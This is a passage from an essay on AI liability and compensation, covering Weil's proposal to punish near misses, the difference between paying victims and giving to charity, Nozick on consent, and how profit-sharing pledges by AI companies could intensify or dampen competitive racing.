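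Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* raises the opposite worry, that suing software developers could halt much of the country's innovation. It lists activities that have received protection from liability, including COVID vaccines, SpaceX launches and social media. Some of these examples show, though, that lawmakers can protect a company from ruinous lawsuits and still arrange for someone to pay the victims. The United States set up a public programme for people injured by COVID vaccines, and it requires launch companies to carry insurance or show that they can pay for damage to outsiders.

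None of this deals with a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts should use smaller accidents to make companies pay for the larger ones they risked. Suppose an AI system does $1 million of damage in an incident that had a one in 1,000 chance of becoming a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $10 billion, and Weil would let the court add punitive damages to reflect it. Companies would then have a strong reason to avoid near misses. The court would have to estimate a probability that experts can only guess at, but ignoring the larger danger would mean treating its expected cost as zero.

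### Charity, consent and the incentive to race

Suppose you get home from the mountains and give $5,000 to a children's hospital instead of paying the cabin's owner. You have been generous, and the hospital may need the money more than he does, but he can still bill you. Repair goes to the person whose right you infringed, who can spend it as he likes, whereas a donor chooses both the cause and the amount. By this standard, the founders' pledge and most of the Foundation's grants are charity.

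A founder could reply that when everyone is at risk, no particular person has a claim to compensation. Eight billion payments of $21 might also do less good than a well-run programme to prevent pandemics, which would protect some of the same people the company has endangered. That is a reasonable case for spending the money collectively, but the founder doesn't have to choose how to spend it. Paying a debt means giving up control of the money, and Anthropic could do that by handing its fund to publicly appointed trustees from several countries and letting them decide.

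Money also can't replace consent. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked why we shouldn't let people infringe each other's rights whenever they pay full compensation. One of his answers was that the person who pays would keep all the gains. If a developer wants my house for a project that will make him $1 million, I can hold out for a share of the million or refuse to sell. If he may demolish the house and pay me what it was worth to me, I lose both options. Nozick also thought people would fear some injuries even if they knew they would be compensated. Both answers apply to an AI company that sends everyone $1,000 for exposing them to a risk they might have refused at any price.

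Compensation can still be the best option left when there is no time to ask permission, as in the cabin case. AI companies have had time to ask, so they should seek a public decision and pay for the harm they do in the meantime.

A promise to share the winnings may even make the race worse. Suppose two companies compete for a prize of $100 billion, and each has promised half its winnings to charities of its own choosing. A founder who cares only about those charities has a strong reason to win, since they would receive $50 billion, and may feel more justified in hurrying than someone who wants the money for personal use. Anthropic's fund strengthens this incentive, because it can receive a larger share of the company as the company grows. An employee with pledged shares is in a similar position.

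O'Keefe and colleagues hoped that sharing would have the opposite effect, and it could if the companies shared with a common fund. If both companies had promised $50 billion to the same fund, the fund would receive the money whichever company won, and our founder would have no charitable reason to hurry. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's fund could partly achieve this by swapping some of their shares, so that each charity would gain from the other company's success. The purpose of the swap would be to make the companies less eager to beat each other, and competition regulators might object to that.
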